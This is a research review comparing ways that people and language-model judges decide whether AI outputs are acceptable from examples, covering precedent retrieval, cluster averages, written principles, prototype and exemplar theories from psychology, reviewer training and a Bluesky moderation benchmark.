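### Writing cases that isolate a difference

The case repository of Feng and colleagues is one way to gather that information. In one of its starting questions, the owner of a mobile game company that shows ads and sells user data asks what legal strategy to follow. The legal experts said the right kind of response would depend on facts such as where the company operates, whether children play the games and whether the advertisers also collect data.

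GPT-4 then wrote three versions of the question that varied the last of these facts. The advertisers collect no data in one version, collect it but keep it to themselves in another, and share it with the company in the third. The public would rate five kinds of response for appropriateness and possible harm, including refusing to answer, asking a follow-up question and giving specific advice that cites the relevant laws.

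Caputo, who later began working with the team, explains that if only one fact changes between two versions of a case and people's verdicts differ, that fact must be the reason. Such cases would also be a hard test for a rule based on distance, since two versions that differ by a sentence would probably have very similar embeddings.

Caputo objects that the experts choose which facts to vary before the public sees any cases, so a fact they overlook never gets tested. Caputo also objects that teaching a model every relevant difference by example could require cases covering almost every possible situation, which wouldn't be feasible. Feng and colleagues add that some generated cases make poor precedents because they omit an important detail or because people have no firm opinion about them. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used the method to align a language model.

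### Testing precedents against written guidelines

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a procedure that combines distance with a judgment about relevance. It has three steps:

1. Software retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case.
2. A person or a language model decides which of them apply as precedents.
3. The most common verdict among the selected cases becomes the decision. If there is a tie, the closest case on either side settles it.

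If the person or model selects no precedents, the closest retrieved case decides the outcome.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and a decision counted as correct if it matched what the moderators had done. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating from one of two groups of people, rounded to a whole number. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had also been targeted by them.

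Chen and Zhang recruited 35 participants who frequented the Reddit communities and 60 who belonged to the two population groups. Some made decisions using precedents, while others ticked the written guidelines that applied and then decided. The guidelines were each community's published rules or, for toxicity, the instructions given to the original raters. The researchers also ran both procedures with a version of GPT-4. The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with guidelines, in percentage points.

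| Community or group | Gain with people | Gain with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Accuracy rose significantly in four of the five groups, for both people and GPT-4. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which would leave less for precedents to clarify.

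The gains are large, but the human part of the experiment was small. Participants judged cases in batches of ten, and the Reddit results come from three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus. A common correction for making five comparisons is to lower the significance cutoff from 0.05 to 0.01. Three of the four significant gains with GPT-4 would meet the stricter cutoff, but none of the human gains clearly would.

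The precedents also contained information that the guidelines lacked. Both toxicity groups had the same guidelines, even though the aim was to reproduce each group's ratings. It would be hard to convey in written instructions how readily a group gives a post a 4 instead of a 3, but past ratings show this directly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better match to how each group uses the scale.

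Chen and Zhang also examined whether precedents need to be binding. After selecting the cases that applied, participants gave their own final decision, which could differ from the verdict of those cases. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines, but in r/AmItheAsshole they were significantly more accurate, by 20 points. For most groups, the evidence that precedents help therefore depends on letting the selected cases determine the result. Chen and Zhang compared both binding precedents and free decisions with the guidelines but did not report a direct test between the two, so the study does not establish that binding precedents are better.

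None of this shows that precedents are better than averages, because the experiment had no condition that compared a new comment with the average kept comment and the average removed one. Chen and Zhang plotted the accuracy of a simple vote among all the retrieved cases but reported no significance test against it, so how much selecting relevant cases helped is also uncertain.

The results on the number of retrieved cases are more relevant to the nearest-precedent rule. Chen and Zhang recalculated the decisions as if the software had retrieved only 1, 3, 5 or 10 cases. They found no significant differences between neighboring settings and no consistent trend across all groups. In most groups, however, accuracy rose with more cases and then leveled off. It leveled off at about three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in r/Games. Accuracy was unpredictable with one or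 three cases, and Chen and Zhang advise against using so few.

When the software retrieves only one case, the procedure becomes the nearest-neighbor classifier. That case decides the outcome even if no one selects it as a precedent, because the closest case decides when there are no precedents. Relevance judgments can therefore affect the outcome only when the software retrieves more than one case. A slight change in the embedding can replace a single precedent, while with fifteen cases it usually changes one vote among several.

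## The case for combining averages, principles and cases

An overseer with 1,000 approved outputs can compare a new one with a single average or with all 1,000. It could also keep 20 averages, each for a group of similar approvals, and accept an output that is close enough to any of them. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2019) treats single averages and nearest neighbors as two ends of one spectrum, with cluster averages in between.

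Another mixture keeps individual cases but adds general principles, written out in words. The evidence for it comes from different experiments.

### Grouping the approvals

The usual way to form the groups is k-means clustering, and Class-RAG, a content-moderation system, uses a library of cluster centers. The overseer chooses the number of clusters, k, and places k centers, often at random. The procedure then repeats two steps:

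1. Assign each approved output to the closest center.
2. Move each center to the average of the outputs assigned to it.

The procedure stops when no output changes groups. It always reaches this point, because neither step can increase the total squared distance between the outputs and their centers. It can end with a poor grouping if the centers start in bad places, so people usually run it several times and keep the result with the smallest total.

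In the nine-point example, the smallest possible total is 126.2 with one cluster, 30 with two, 4 with three and 3 with four. With nine clusters it is zero, because every output is its own center, so the total can't determine k by itself. A common rule of thumb is to stop adding clusters when another one would lower the total only slightly. Here that gives three clusters: the two groups of four, and the odd approval at (9,2) alone.

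Using more clusters preserves more detail, but each average depends on fewer outputs, so a single new approval shifts it more. Small clusters are less of a problem if their members are similar, because there are smaller differences to average out.

### Who sets the odd approval aside

Cluster averages do well on the nine-point example if somebody first removes the odd approval. The averages are then (2.5, 2.5) and (7.5, 7.5). With a threshold of 2, the overseer accepts B, which is 1.58 from the upper average. It flags A and D, which are both 3.54 from the closest average, and C, which is 6.67 away. Only the verdict on D is wrong. The result is worse if the odd approval stays in.

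| Treatment of (9,2) | Cluster averages | Accepted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside | (2.5, 2.5), (7.5, 7.5) | B | D |
| Kept, two clusters | (2.5, 2.5), (7.8, 6.4) | none | B, D |
| Kept, three clusters | (2.5, 2.5), (7.5, 7.5), (9, 2) | B, C | C, D |

With two clusters, the odd approval joins the upper group and pulls that group's average away from B. Adding a third cluster gives the odd approval its own region, as the nearest-precedent rule does.

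Much of the improvement therefore comes from removing one approval, a decision k-means doesn't make. The nine positions don't show whether (9,2) was a mistake, so whoever is responsible for the approved set has to read the output and find out why a reviewer accepted it. An automatic rule could discard every cluster with a single member, but it would also discard the first approval of any new kind of output, including D.

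Rejected outputs make the decision easier to automate. Zubek and Kuncheva describe an editing method, devised by Wilson in 1972, that deletes an example when most of its nearest neighbors have the other label. If the overseer had rejected several outputs around (9,2), this method would delete the approval. With only approved outputs, all the neighbors have the same label, so the method deletes nothing.

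### Letting the examples determine the number of clusters

Allen and colleagues replaced the choice of k with a distance threshold. Their method starts with one average per class and goes through the examples in turn. An example that is farther than the threshold from every existing average in its class starts a new cluster. A very high threshold leaves one average per class, while a very low one gives almost every example its own average.

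They tested the method on two image tasks. In one, a program had to identify which of ten alphabets a handwritten character came from, given ten example characters from each. In the other, it sorted photographs into five kinds, given five examples of each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Single average | Cluster averages | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabets | 65.6 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
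| Photographs | 66.1 | 68.1 | 59.4 |

The characters of an alphabet don't look alike, so their average describes none of them well. Photographs of one kind of thing apparently form a single loose group, where averaging helps and relying on the closest example hurts. Cluster averages were best or nearly best on both tasks. This is the main argument for them, because the overseer doesn't have to know in advance which situation it is in.

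Allen and colleagues also trained networks on 40% of the characters in each alphabet and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 94.9% with cluster averages and 77.7% with single averages. However, the networks always chose among competing classes, each with its own examples. An overseer whose only examples are approved outputs has no competing class to compare a new output with.

### How two fields describe the scale

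Machine learning has many methods for positions between the two ends. Zubek and Kuncheva estimate that there are more than 150 ways to choose the reference points for a nearest-neighbor classifier. Some delete redundant or misleading examples, and others replace examples with averages. One family scores each possible set of reference points by its errors and its size:

score = w × error rate + (1 − w) × (points kept / examples available)

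The best option is the one with the lowest score, and the weight w sets how much accuracy matters relative to size. Suppose 1,000 examples give an error rate of 5% and 20 cluster averages give 6%. If w is 0.9, keeping all 1,000 examples scores 0.145 and keeping the 20 averages scores 0.056, so the averages are the better choice despite their higher error rate. An overseer needs rejected outputs to use this formula properly, because the error rate should include misses.

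Psychologists developed similar models to explain how people learn categories. The SUSTAIN model of Love, Medin and Gureckis starts with a simple structure and adds a cluster after a surprise, such as learning that a bat is a mammal, not a bird. Zubek and Kuncheva matched SUSTAIN to a machine-learning method that stores an example only if the examples already stored would misclassify it. They found no psychological counterpart to Wilson's method of deleting misleading examples, probably because the classic experiments used small, carefully designed categories that had no such examples.

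The Varying Abstraction Model covers the whole scale from individual examples to a single average. It divides a category's examples into groups and represents each group by its average. Four examples can be grouped in 15 ways, from four groups of one to one group of four, and five examples can be grouped in 52 ways. In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms applied the model to experiments in which people learned one category of five items and another of four. This gave 15 × 52 = 780 versions of the model, and they fitted every version to 30 sets of results.

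The version with a single average per category was never the best fit. The version that kept every example was the best fit for only two of the 30 sets, but it had the best average rank across all of them. Its small number of best fits is weak evidence against it, since it had 779 competitors, many almost identical to it. The exception was a group of experiments in which people had to answer quickly, where the single-average version ranked second and the version that kept every example ranked 81st.

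Lee and Vanpaemel (2007), in *Exemplars, Prototypes, Similarities and Rules in Category Representation*, treated choosing among groupings as estimating a number, θ. Their version starts with every example separate. At each stage, it merges two groups with probability θ and otherwise stops. With four examples and θ = 0.7, the chance that all four stay separate is 0.3, and the chance that they all merge into one average is 0.7³, or 0.34. The other 13 groupings share the remaining 0.36. A second number controls how strongly similarity affects which examples are merged.

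Lee and Vanpaemel analyzed a different collection of 30 data sets and found groupings all along the scale. On the same task, one person could keep nearly every example while another used a single average. In one data set, the best grouping was an average plus a separate outlier. In two others, the model had merged very dissimilar items, which made sense only if people were ignoring the items at the edges. Lee and Vanpaemel concluded that a better model would allow items to be deleted as well as merged, and the odd approval at (9,2) needs to be deleted.

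An overseer can also move along the scale without clusters, by using the exemplar method that Xu and colleagues tried on everyday objects and adjusting how sharply similarity falls with distance. If similarity is exp(−c × distance) and two approvals are 1 and 2 units away, the closer one counts 1.1 times as much when c is 0.1 and 148 times as much when c is 5. Raising c therefore shifts influence from the whole approved set towards the closest precedent. In *Abstraction and Generalization*, Zubek and Kuncheva compared models on three artificial and three natural sets of categories. The Varying Abstraction Model performed well on categories that called for different amounts of averaging, and so did a model that kept every example but adjusted this sensitivity to distance. Clusters save storage and leave reviewers less to inspect, but they may not be necessary for accuracy.

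### Written principles with retrieved cases

Clustering and changes in sensitivity do not explain why an overseer approved an action. The overseer approved an agent's deletion of old log files from a test server because nobody needed them, and can write that reason down as a principle. The principle then gives the overseer a general standard for new situations, and the cases show how to apply it.

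Databricks, a data and AI company, designed *MemAlign* for language models that judge other models' outputs. The method builds both principles and cases from expert feedback. In one of its examples, a customer complains about being charged twice, and a support bot correctly explains that one charge will be reversed. The judge approves the reply, but an expert finds it too cold and wants it to begin with reassurance.

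The expert explains the problem in ordinary language. MemAlign turns these explanations into general guidelines, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language", and stores individual examples, particularly ones the judge got wrong. For each new output, the judge receives all the guidelines and the most relevant examples (five in Databricks' tests). Experts can delete or overwrite old records when their standards change.

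Databricks gave MemAlign up to 50 training examples per dataset and mostly used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It compared MemAlign with prompt optimizers, programs that improve a judge's instructions by trial and error. On new examples, MemAlign was better at judging whether answers were correct and about as good on the other criteria. On ten of the datasets, learning from the feedback cost about $0.03 and took 40 seconds, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for the optimizers. Each later judgment can take up to a second longer because the software searches the stored examples.

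Databricks removed each part in turn to test whether both were necessary, and agreement with the benchmark's reference scores fell both times. It measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 only if the scores match exactly. If the reference scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.71.

This is the most direct evidence for combining principles with cases, but it is limited. The test used one judge model and one dataset, about whether a model understands technical jargon. The evidence also comes from the company that developed the method.

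### A broader test of the same mixture

Hassell, Zhang and colleagues at Megagon Labs tested a similar design with six models and seven datasets in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025). Three datasets involved medical facts, citations or sorting a list by several conditions. The other four involved predicting which of two games, books, films or anime titles a particular user would prefer.

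The model first answered a set of training questions. It then saw the correct answers and wrote a critique of each attempt, explaining the particular case and drawing a more general lesson. The researchers stored these critiques as cases and had the model summarize them into a list of advice. For each new question, they gave the model the advice, the five most similar cases or both. The table shows the average gains in accuracy, in percentage points.

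| Material given to the model | Gain over no material | Gain over labeled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Five cases with correct answers only | 3.5 | – |
| General advice only | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Five cases with critiques | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Five cases with critiques, plus advice | 8.1 | 4.6 |

Cases with critiques account for most of the improvement, and general advice adds only about half a point. Across the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the advice raised accuracy in 21, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in five. Chance could easily produce that split. The study therefore strongly supports explained cases but only weakly supports the claim that principles add to them, which makes Databricks' result look less general.

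Hassell and colleagues compare the use of cases to nearest-neighbor methods, which generalize only after a new question arrives, and only from the examples nearest to it. A summary has to work for every question at once, which is easier when one procedure fits them all, as in the sorting task. There, GPT-5 scored 81.6% with no material, 96.8% with cases, 98.0% with advice and 99.2% with both. The advice may also help when there are few cases. On the same task, three models given both cases and advice from a quarter of the training data did at least as well as they did with cases alone from all of it.

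Some of the gains had little to do with better standards. The small model gpt-oss-20b scored 34% on the sorting task with labeled cases and 72% with general advice. On 60% of the questions with labeled cases, it reached the length limit before giving an answer, compared with 12% with the advice.

Accuracy also rose with the number of retrieved cases. With GPT-4o-mini, mean accuracy across the seven datasets was 60.6% with one case, 63.4% with five and 64.7% with ten. This agrees with Chen and Zhang's advice against relying on very few precedents.

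### Why a principle is not an average

Principles and averages both condense many cases. An average gives every approval equal weight, and anyone can recompute a distance from it, whereas a language model that writes a principle may leave out some cases or misinterpret the reason behind them. Hassell and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated their own mistaken view even after being given the correct answer, so the researchers made each critique begin by restating that answer.

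Unlike an average, a principle can contain an exception or a prohibition. It can also cover an output whose wording resembles nothing in the approved set, such as a refusal to guess how much weight a balcony can hold. But the judge must interpret a principle each time, which brings back the disagreements over wording that led overseers to use examples.

A wrong explanation can also do more harm than a bare example. When Hassell and colleagues gave GPT-5 critiques arguing for a wrong answer to the sorting question it faced, its accuracy was 26%, compared with 81.6% without help.

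Neither Databricks nor Megagon Labs tested a numerical average, so the experiments with written principles can't show whether an overseer should add averages to its precedents. A direct test would give one judge the same five retrieved cases in every condition and add either nothing, written guidelines, or the approved output closest to each cluster average.

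## How people judge from examples

People approve most of the outputs in an approved set, and they often judge new outputs too. A program follows whichever rule its designer chose, but reviewers who have read several hundred approved replies may not know how they themselves judge a new one. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge from examples by teaching them artificial categories and testing them on new items. Prototype theories hold that people compare a new item with an average they have formed of each category, while exemplar theories hold that they compare it with the individual examples they remember.

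### An average that nobody had seen

In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele published experiments with patterns of dots. They made several distorted versions of each pattern by moving its dots. Participants learned to sort these versions by the original they came from, but never saw the originals during training. Each original is close to the average of its distorted versions, since movements in different directions tend to cancel out.

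Diamond's *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills* summarizes experiments in which people learn to classify distorted versions of patterns without seeing the originals. Adults usually then classify the originals about as reliably as the patterns they trained on, and more reliably than new distortions from the same categories.

This looks like strong evidence for the prototype rule, but Posner and Keele's abstract leaves open when people do the averaging (Psychology Software Tools reproduces it alongside a version of the experiment). People might form the average while learning, or they might store only the examples and combine them when they first see the original.

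### The case for stored examples

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer designed a test in 1978 that could separate the two theories. Each item had four features with two possible values, written here as 1 and 0. Participants learned these nine items:

| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

Each feature is usually 1 in category A, so the category's prototype is 1111. The items 1110 and 1010 differ only in the second feature, where 1110 matches the prototype. Someone who relies on prototypes should therefore find 1110 at least as easy to classify as 1010, however much attention they pay to each feature.

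Comparison with individual examples favors 1010, which differs by one feature from two other members of A and from no member of B. In contrast, 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and from two members of B. Participants found 1010 easier.

In Medin and Schaffer's context model, which explains this result, the similarity of two items starts at 1 and is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for each feature on which they differ. If that number is 0.2, the total similarity of 1010 to the members of A, including itself, is 1.416, and its total similarity to the members of B is 0.128, so A has 92% of the combined total. For 1110, the same calculation gives 76%.

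Researchers used these nine items in more than 30 experiments, and the results usually favored exemplar models. Zubek and Kuncheva report that the psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected that the categories are too small and too confusing to represent natural ones. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 participants got through all nine items without an error even once in 32 attempts. When a category has so little structure, memorizing its members may be the only strategy that works. A reviewer might also have to memorize a small approved set of miscellaneous outputs, but would not have to memorize a few hundred similar refund emails.

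### A weighted vote of all the examples

In the 1980s, Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to features that vary by degree, such as length. The result, the generalized context model, has three steps. The first measures the distance between a new item z and each remembered example x:

d(z, x) = w₁|z₁ − x₁| + w₂|z₂ − x₂| + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1 and represent how much attention the person pays to each feature. (This is the simplest version of the distance, and others use straight-line distance.) The second step turns distance into similarity, which falls exponentially:

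similarity(z, x) = exp(−c × d(z, x))

The number c sets how sharply similarity falls as two items differ more. If they differ on several features, the exponential of the summed differences equals the product of a separate exponential for each feature, so the similarities multiply as they do in Medin and Schaffer's model.

The third step adds up the similarities for each category. If Sₐ is the total for the approved examples and Sᵣ the total for the rejected ones, then:

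P(approve z) = Sₐ^γ / (Sₐ^γ + Sᵣ^γ)

In the original model γ is 1, so the probability of approval equals the approved examples' share of the total.

Suppose a reviewer remembers one rejected email at distance 1 from a new email and three approved emails at distance 1.5. With c = 1, the rejected email has a similarity of 0.37 and each approved one 0.22, so the approved total is 0.67. The probability of approval is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.37), or about 65%. A nearest-neighbor classifier would reject the new email because the closest example was rejected, but here the three approved emails together outweigh it. With c = 5, the probability of approval falls to 20% because the rejected email outweighs the three approved ones combined.

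Exemplar theory offers less support for the nearest-precedent rule than its name suggests. The model compares a new item with individual examples, but all of them affect the judgment, not just the nearest one.

Patil, Kopeć and colleagues explain in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* how γ can represent the limits of memory. Suppose the reviewer recalls examples one at a time, and those more similar to the email are more likely to come to mind. Each recalled example counts as a vote, and the reviewer decides once one side is γ votes ahead. If γ is 1, the first example decides the verdict, and the reviewer approves the email 65% of the time. If γ is 4, the reviewer approves it 92% of the time. A reviewer who recalls few examples will therefore sometimes give different verdicts on the same output, even when their standards haven't changed.

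The model computes its second total, Sᵣ, from rejected examples. If a category has none stored, researchers can replace Sᵣ with a constant. Each approval then adds to Sₐ, so a reviewer who judged this way would grow more lenient with each approval unless the constant rose too.

The same arithmetic can reproduce the dot-pattern results even if participants store no average. Suppose a participant remembers four distorted patterns, each 1 unit from the original. If the distortions are independent, any two distorted patterns are about 1.41 units apart. With c = 0.5, total similarity to the four memories is 2.43 for the unseen original, 2.48 for a training pattern and 1.97 for a new distortion. The original scores almost as high as the training patterns because it is fairly close to all four memories.

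Hintzman's *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (1986) presents MINERVA 2, a computer simulation of memory that stores every experience separately. Given a category's name, it activates all the memories at once, each in proportion to its similarity to the name, and their combined content amounts to a prototype. A reviewer who can describe a typical good reply may likewise be constructing that description on the spot from remembered replies.

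### The dispute over prototypes

Most early comparisons of prototype and exemplar models used only responses from the end of learning, when participants had seen each item many times. In 1998, Smith and Minda fitted both kinds of model to people's responses at every stage. The exemplar model fitted better even early on when the categories were small and poorly separated, but the prototype model had a strong early advantage, which faded slowly, when they were larger and better separated.

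One task used 14 six-letter nonsense words, seven in each of two categories. Six words in each category differed from its prototype by at most one letter. The seventh was an exception that resembled the other category's prototype. A person who gave every letter equal weight and used only prototypes would classify 12 words correctly but keep getting the two exceptions wrong. Learning the exceptions requires some memory of individual words, which would explain why people relied more on stored examples as training went on.

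In 2002, Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied that the comparison was unfair because the exemplar model lacked the response-scaling parameter, γ. People often answer more consistently than the original model predicts. If someone's memories favor approval by 65 to 35, the original model predicts approval 65% of the time, but the person may approve every time.

The prototype model can produce such consistent answers without γ. It uses a single similarity per category, exp(−c × distance), so raising this to the power γ is the same as multiplying c by γ. The exemplar model adds several similarities together before applying the power, so c cannot replace γ, because raising c makes the answers more decisive but also reduces the influence of distant examples.

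With γ included, the exemplar model accounted for Smith and Minda's results. But an extra parameter makes a model more flexible, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Zubek and Kuncheva warn that exemplar models can overfit, matching the responses they were fitted to without predicting others. Nosofsky and Zaki's model also predicted people's answers to new items better than the prototype models did, which is therefore the more persuasive part of their reply.

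The two sides also disagreed about dot patterns. Smith and Minda found that people accepted the original pattern and its closest variants more often, relative to other patterns, than the exemplar model predicted. Zaki and Nosofsky (2007) found that people learn a great deal about the category during the test. If many test patterns cluster around the original, the test can strengthen the preference for it. Similarly, a reviewer who reads hundreds of outputs a week could come to see whatever the AI system usually writes as normal, even if nobody has approved it.

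### Exceptions and forgetting

The shift toward stored examples is puzzling because people forget specific items faster than they forget the gist. In *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024) suspected that the shift depended on how often the experiments repeated each item. In ordinary life, something a person has not encountered for a long time is less likely to come up again, but in Smith and Minda's task every word recurred at the same rate.

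Devraj and colleagues gave 60 people the 14 nonsense words at a steady rate, for 616 trials in all. Another 60 saw each word often when it was new and then less and less often, much as words recur in newspaper headlines. With steady repetition, accuracy rose from 62% to 73% and the exemplar model's advantage grew, as in the 1998 study. With the more realistic pattern, accuracy fell from 92% soon after a word's introduction to 81% by the end, and the exemplar model's advantage shrank. These conclusions held when the researchers added a response-scaling parameter.

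The realistic condition also introduced the words gradually, so participants had fewer to remember at first. The researchers checked periods in which the number of words stayed the same and found the same trend.

A second experiment varied the number of exceptions. The exemplar model's advantage was larger with four exceptions than with two. With no exceptions, the two models fitted almost equally well, since they made nearly the same predictions.

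These results suggest a weakness in unaided human oversight. A reviewer who approved an unusual output months ago may have forgotten it but still have a general sense of what good outputs are like. The reviewer would then rely on something close to an average in the cases where a particular precedent matters most. Software that displays relevant precedents can make up for this. The human participants in Chen and Zhang's moderation experiment had the past cases in front of them, so their results depended much less on memory.

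Brain imaging gives some support to both theories. Zubek and Kuncheva describe a 2016 study by Iordan and colleagues, who showed people pictures of everyday objects that ranged from typical to unusual. Typical objects generally produced brain activity that resembled the activity for their own category and differed from that for other categories. In one region, however, the least typical objects showed this pattern most strongly. Zubek and Kuncheva suggest that people may keep both typical and atypical examples in memory. But finding information in a brain region doesn't establish that people use it to decide.

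Remembering examples would also preserve how much a category's members vary, which an average alone leaves out. Zubek and Kuncheva note that a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary more in size.

### From nonsense words to AI outputs

Judging an AI output differs from these tasks in ways that could favor either theory. A reviewer has to decide which of a chatbot reply's many features are relevant, whereas the experimenter has already decided that what matters in a nonsense word is its six letters. The reviewer may also know why an earlier reply was acceptable, while a nonsense word is assigned to its category arbitrarily. Reasoning about a policy could override resemblance to a prototype or to a precedent.

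Participants in Devraj and colleagues' experiments learned after every trial whether they were right, and those in the steady condition saw each word 44 times. A reviewer, by contrast, may read an output once and never find out whether approving it was a mistake. That leaves little chance to memorize individual outputs, which favors judging by a general impression. But approved sets often contain several kinds of output and some exceptions, which an average handles poorly.

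A reviewer's judgments will probably look like comparisons with an average when the task is uniform and there are many similar approvals. They will probably depend more on particular cases when the approved set is small or full of exceptions, provided the reviewer remembers those cases or can look them up. People also seem to differ in how they judge, as studies using models of varying abstraction found.

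### Typical cases or the full range

An organization can choose which examples its reviewers learn from. If people consult only a few memories at a time, a borderline example can come to mind at the wrong moment and mislead them. That would be a reason to use idealized training, in which the examples are clearer than the cases people will meet in practice, rather than a representative sample with the same share of borderline cases as the work itself.

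Patil and colleagues used the generalized context model to calculate which 20 examples would best teach a learner to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. Long lines usually belonged to one category and short lines to the other, but near the boundary the correct label was partly random, so even the best possible rule would be wrong 21.6% of the time. The table shows the predicted error rates for a learner who consults few memories, with γ set to 4.8 to match earlier human data, and for one who consults many, with γ ten times higher.

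| Training examples | Few memories | Many memories |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases, far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Evenly spread on each side | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random sample (average) | 33.2% | 26.2% |

The researchers then trained 600 people online, each on one of the four kinds of set, and tested everyone on the same 60 lines covering the whole range. The groups trained on clear cases and on evenly spread cases did significantly better than the other two, and did not differ significantly from each other. The group trained on cases close to the boundary did worst. Across all groups, 97% of participants could tell which of the two lines nearest the boundary was longer, so poor eyesight cannot explain that result.

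The random sample had a further disadvantage because some of its labels went against the usual pattern, while the other three sets had perfectly consistent labels. But consistent labels did not guarantee better performance. The group trained on examples close to the boundary had them and still did worse than the group trained on the random sample.

These findings complicate Mowshowitz's objection that examples with obvious answers teach little about difficult cases, because obvious examples can better prepare a person with limited memory for a test that includes difficult ones. The findings also suggest caution in training reviewers on pairs of cases that differ by a single fact, as in the repository of Feng and colleagues, since such pairs lie close to the boundary by design. But a reviewer can read both cases side by side with the relevant fact pointed out, whereas Patil and colleagues'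 participants saw one line at a time and received no explanation.

Most oversight is more complicated than judging line length, which is a single feature. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, tried the method on breast X-rays, which participants classified as normal or showing a tumor. One group trained only on images that people in a preliminary study had found relatively unambiguous, and the other trained on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test that mixed several types of image, but it had trouble with test images that were very unlike those it had trained on.

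That exception fits Posner and Keele's experiments, in which people who learned more varied dot patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. A training set for reviewers should therefore contain clear examples of every kind of output they are likely to see. A set of only clear refund emails would not prepare them for a password reset. Patil and colleagues suggest that training might start with easy cases and move gradually to harder ones, but they did not test the order.

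The argument for clear cases applies to examples that reviewers have to remember. A searchable collection of precedents can also include unusual and borderline approvals, because a reviewer who can read the fifteen closest cases does not depend on whichever one comes to mind.

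## Typical and similar examples in content moderation

Social media platforms keep large archives of past moderation decisions, and a language model that checks new posts can read some of those decisions first. These can be typical violations, which lie near the average of their kind, or the past cases that most resemble the post under review. Choosing between the two is close to choosing between the prototype and nearest-precedent rules, and Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this choice directly in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

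### ModerationBench

Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. There are four sets of 1,000:

- random posts from the whole platform
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labeled as violations, spread evenly over nine labels such as "porn", "threat" and "rude"
- unlabeled posts that closely resemble those violations
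- posts from verified organizations, such as news outlets, universities and government bodies

Two of the researchers independently judged every post against Bluesky's definitions of the labels, and a third settled most of the disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813. They judged 83.7% of the labeled posts, 34.6% of the lookalikes and none of the organizations' posts to be unsafe. For random posts, the paper gives the unsafe share as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another.

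The researchers then tested ten vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. Each model received a short definition of every label, ten example posts for each of the nine labels and ten safe examples. The researchers chose the examples in three ways. Random examples could be any posts with the right label. Typical examples ("prototypical" in the paper) were the ten posts closest to the average embedding of all posts with that label. Similar examples ("contextual" in the paper) were the ten posts with that label closest to the post under review, so they changed with every post. None of the examples came from the 4,000 test posts.

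### More false alarms with similar examples

On random posts, the models raised about twice as many false alarms with similar examples as with typical ones. The table also shows the number of these false alarms that were for "rude" and the cost of running two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, on the whole benchmark.

| Guidance | Mean false-alarm rate | False alarms for "rude" | Cost, Gemini 3.5 | Cost, GPT-5.6 |
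|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 17.2% | 700 | $158 | $819 |
| Typical examples | 13.6% | 523 | $113 | $2,001 |
| Similar examples | 28.7% | 1,247 | $494 | $2,553 |
| Full written policy, no examples | – | – | $41 | $63 |

Because unsafe posts are so rare, even the lowest of these rates is high. If a model caught every unsafe post, about one in six of its flags would be correct with typical examples, and about one in twelve with similar examples.

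"Rude" accounted for 2,470 of the 5,707 false alarms across all models and methods, far more than any other label. Majumdar and colleagues write that its share grew sharply with similar examples, but the published rates imply that it rose only from about 40% to 45%, so similar examples increased false alarms in general. One model, Gemma 3, wrongly labeled 30 posts "sexual" with typical examples and 176 with similar ones. The researchers suggest that the models matched posts on superficial words and images, not on what each label covers.

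The problem was worst in the weaker models. With similar examples, Gemma 3 flagged 55.1% of random posts, and Llama 4 flagged 30.9% of the organizations' posts, none of which was unsafe. By contrast, Gemini 3.5 raised between 4 and 23 false alarms with each kind of example and always flagged fewer than 6% of the random posts.

The researchers also gave the models Bluesky's full written policy, about 3,000 words, without examples. On random posts, Gemini had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with typical examples, a difference of one post. The published precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 24 unsafe posts, of which Gemini caught 16 either way, with 13 false alarms using the policy and 14 using the examples. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 with the policy and 0.42 with typical examples, while the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. Other open-weight models, such as the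 Qwen series, also did worse with examples than with the policy. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it caught only about three of the unsafe posts.

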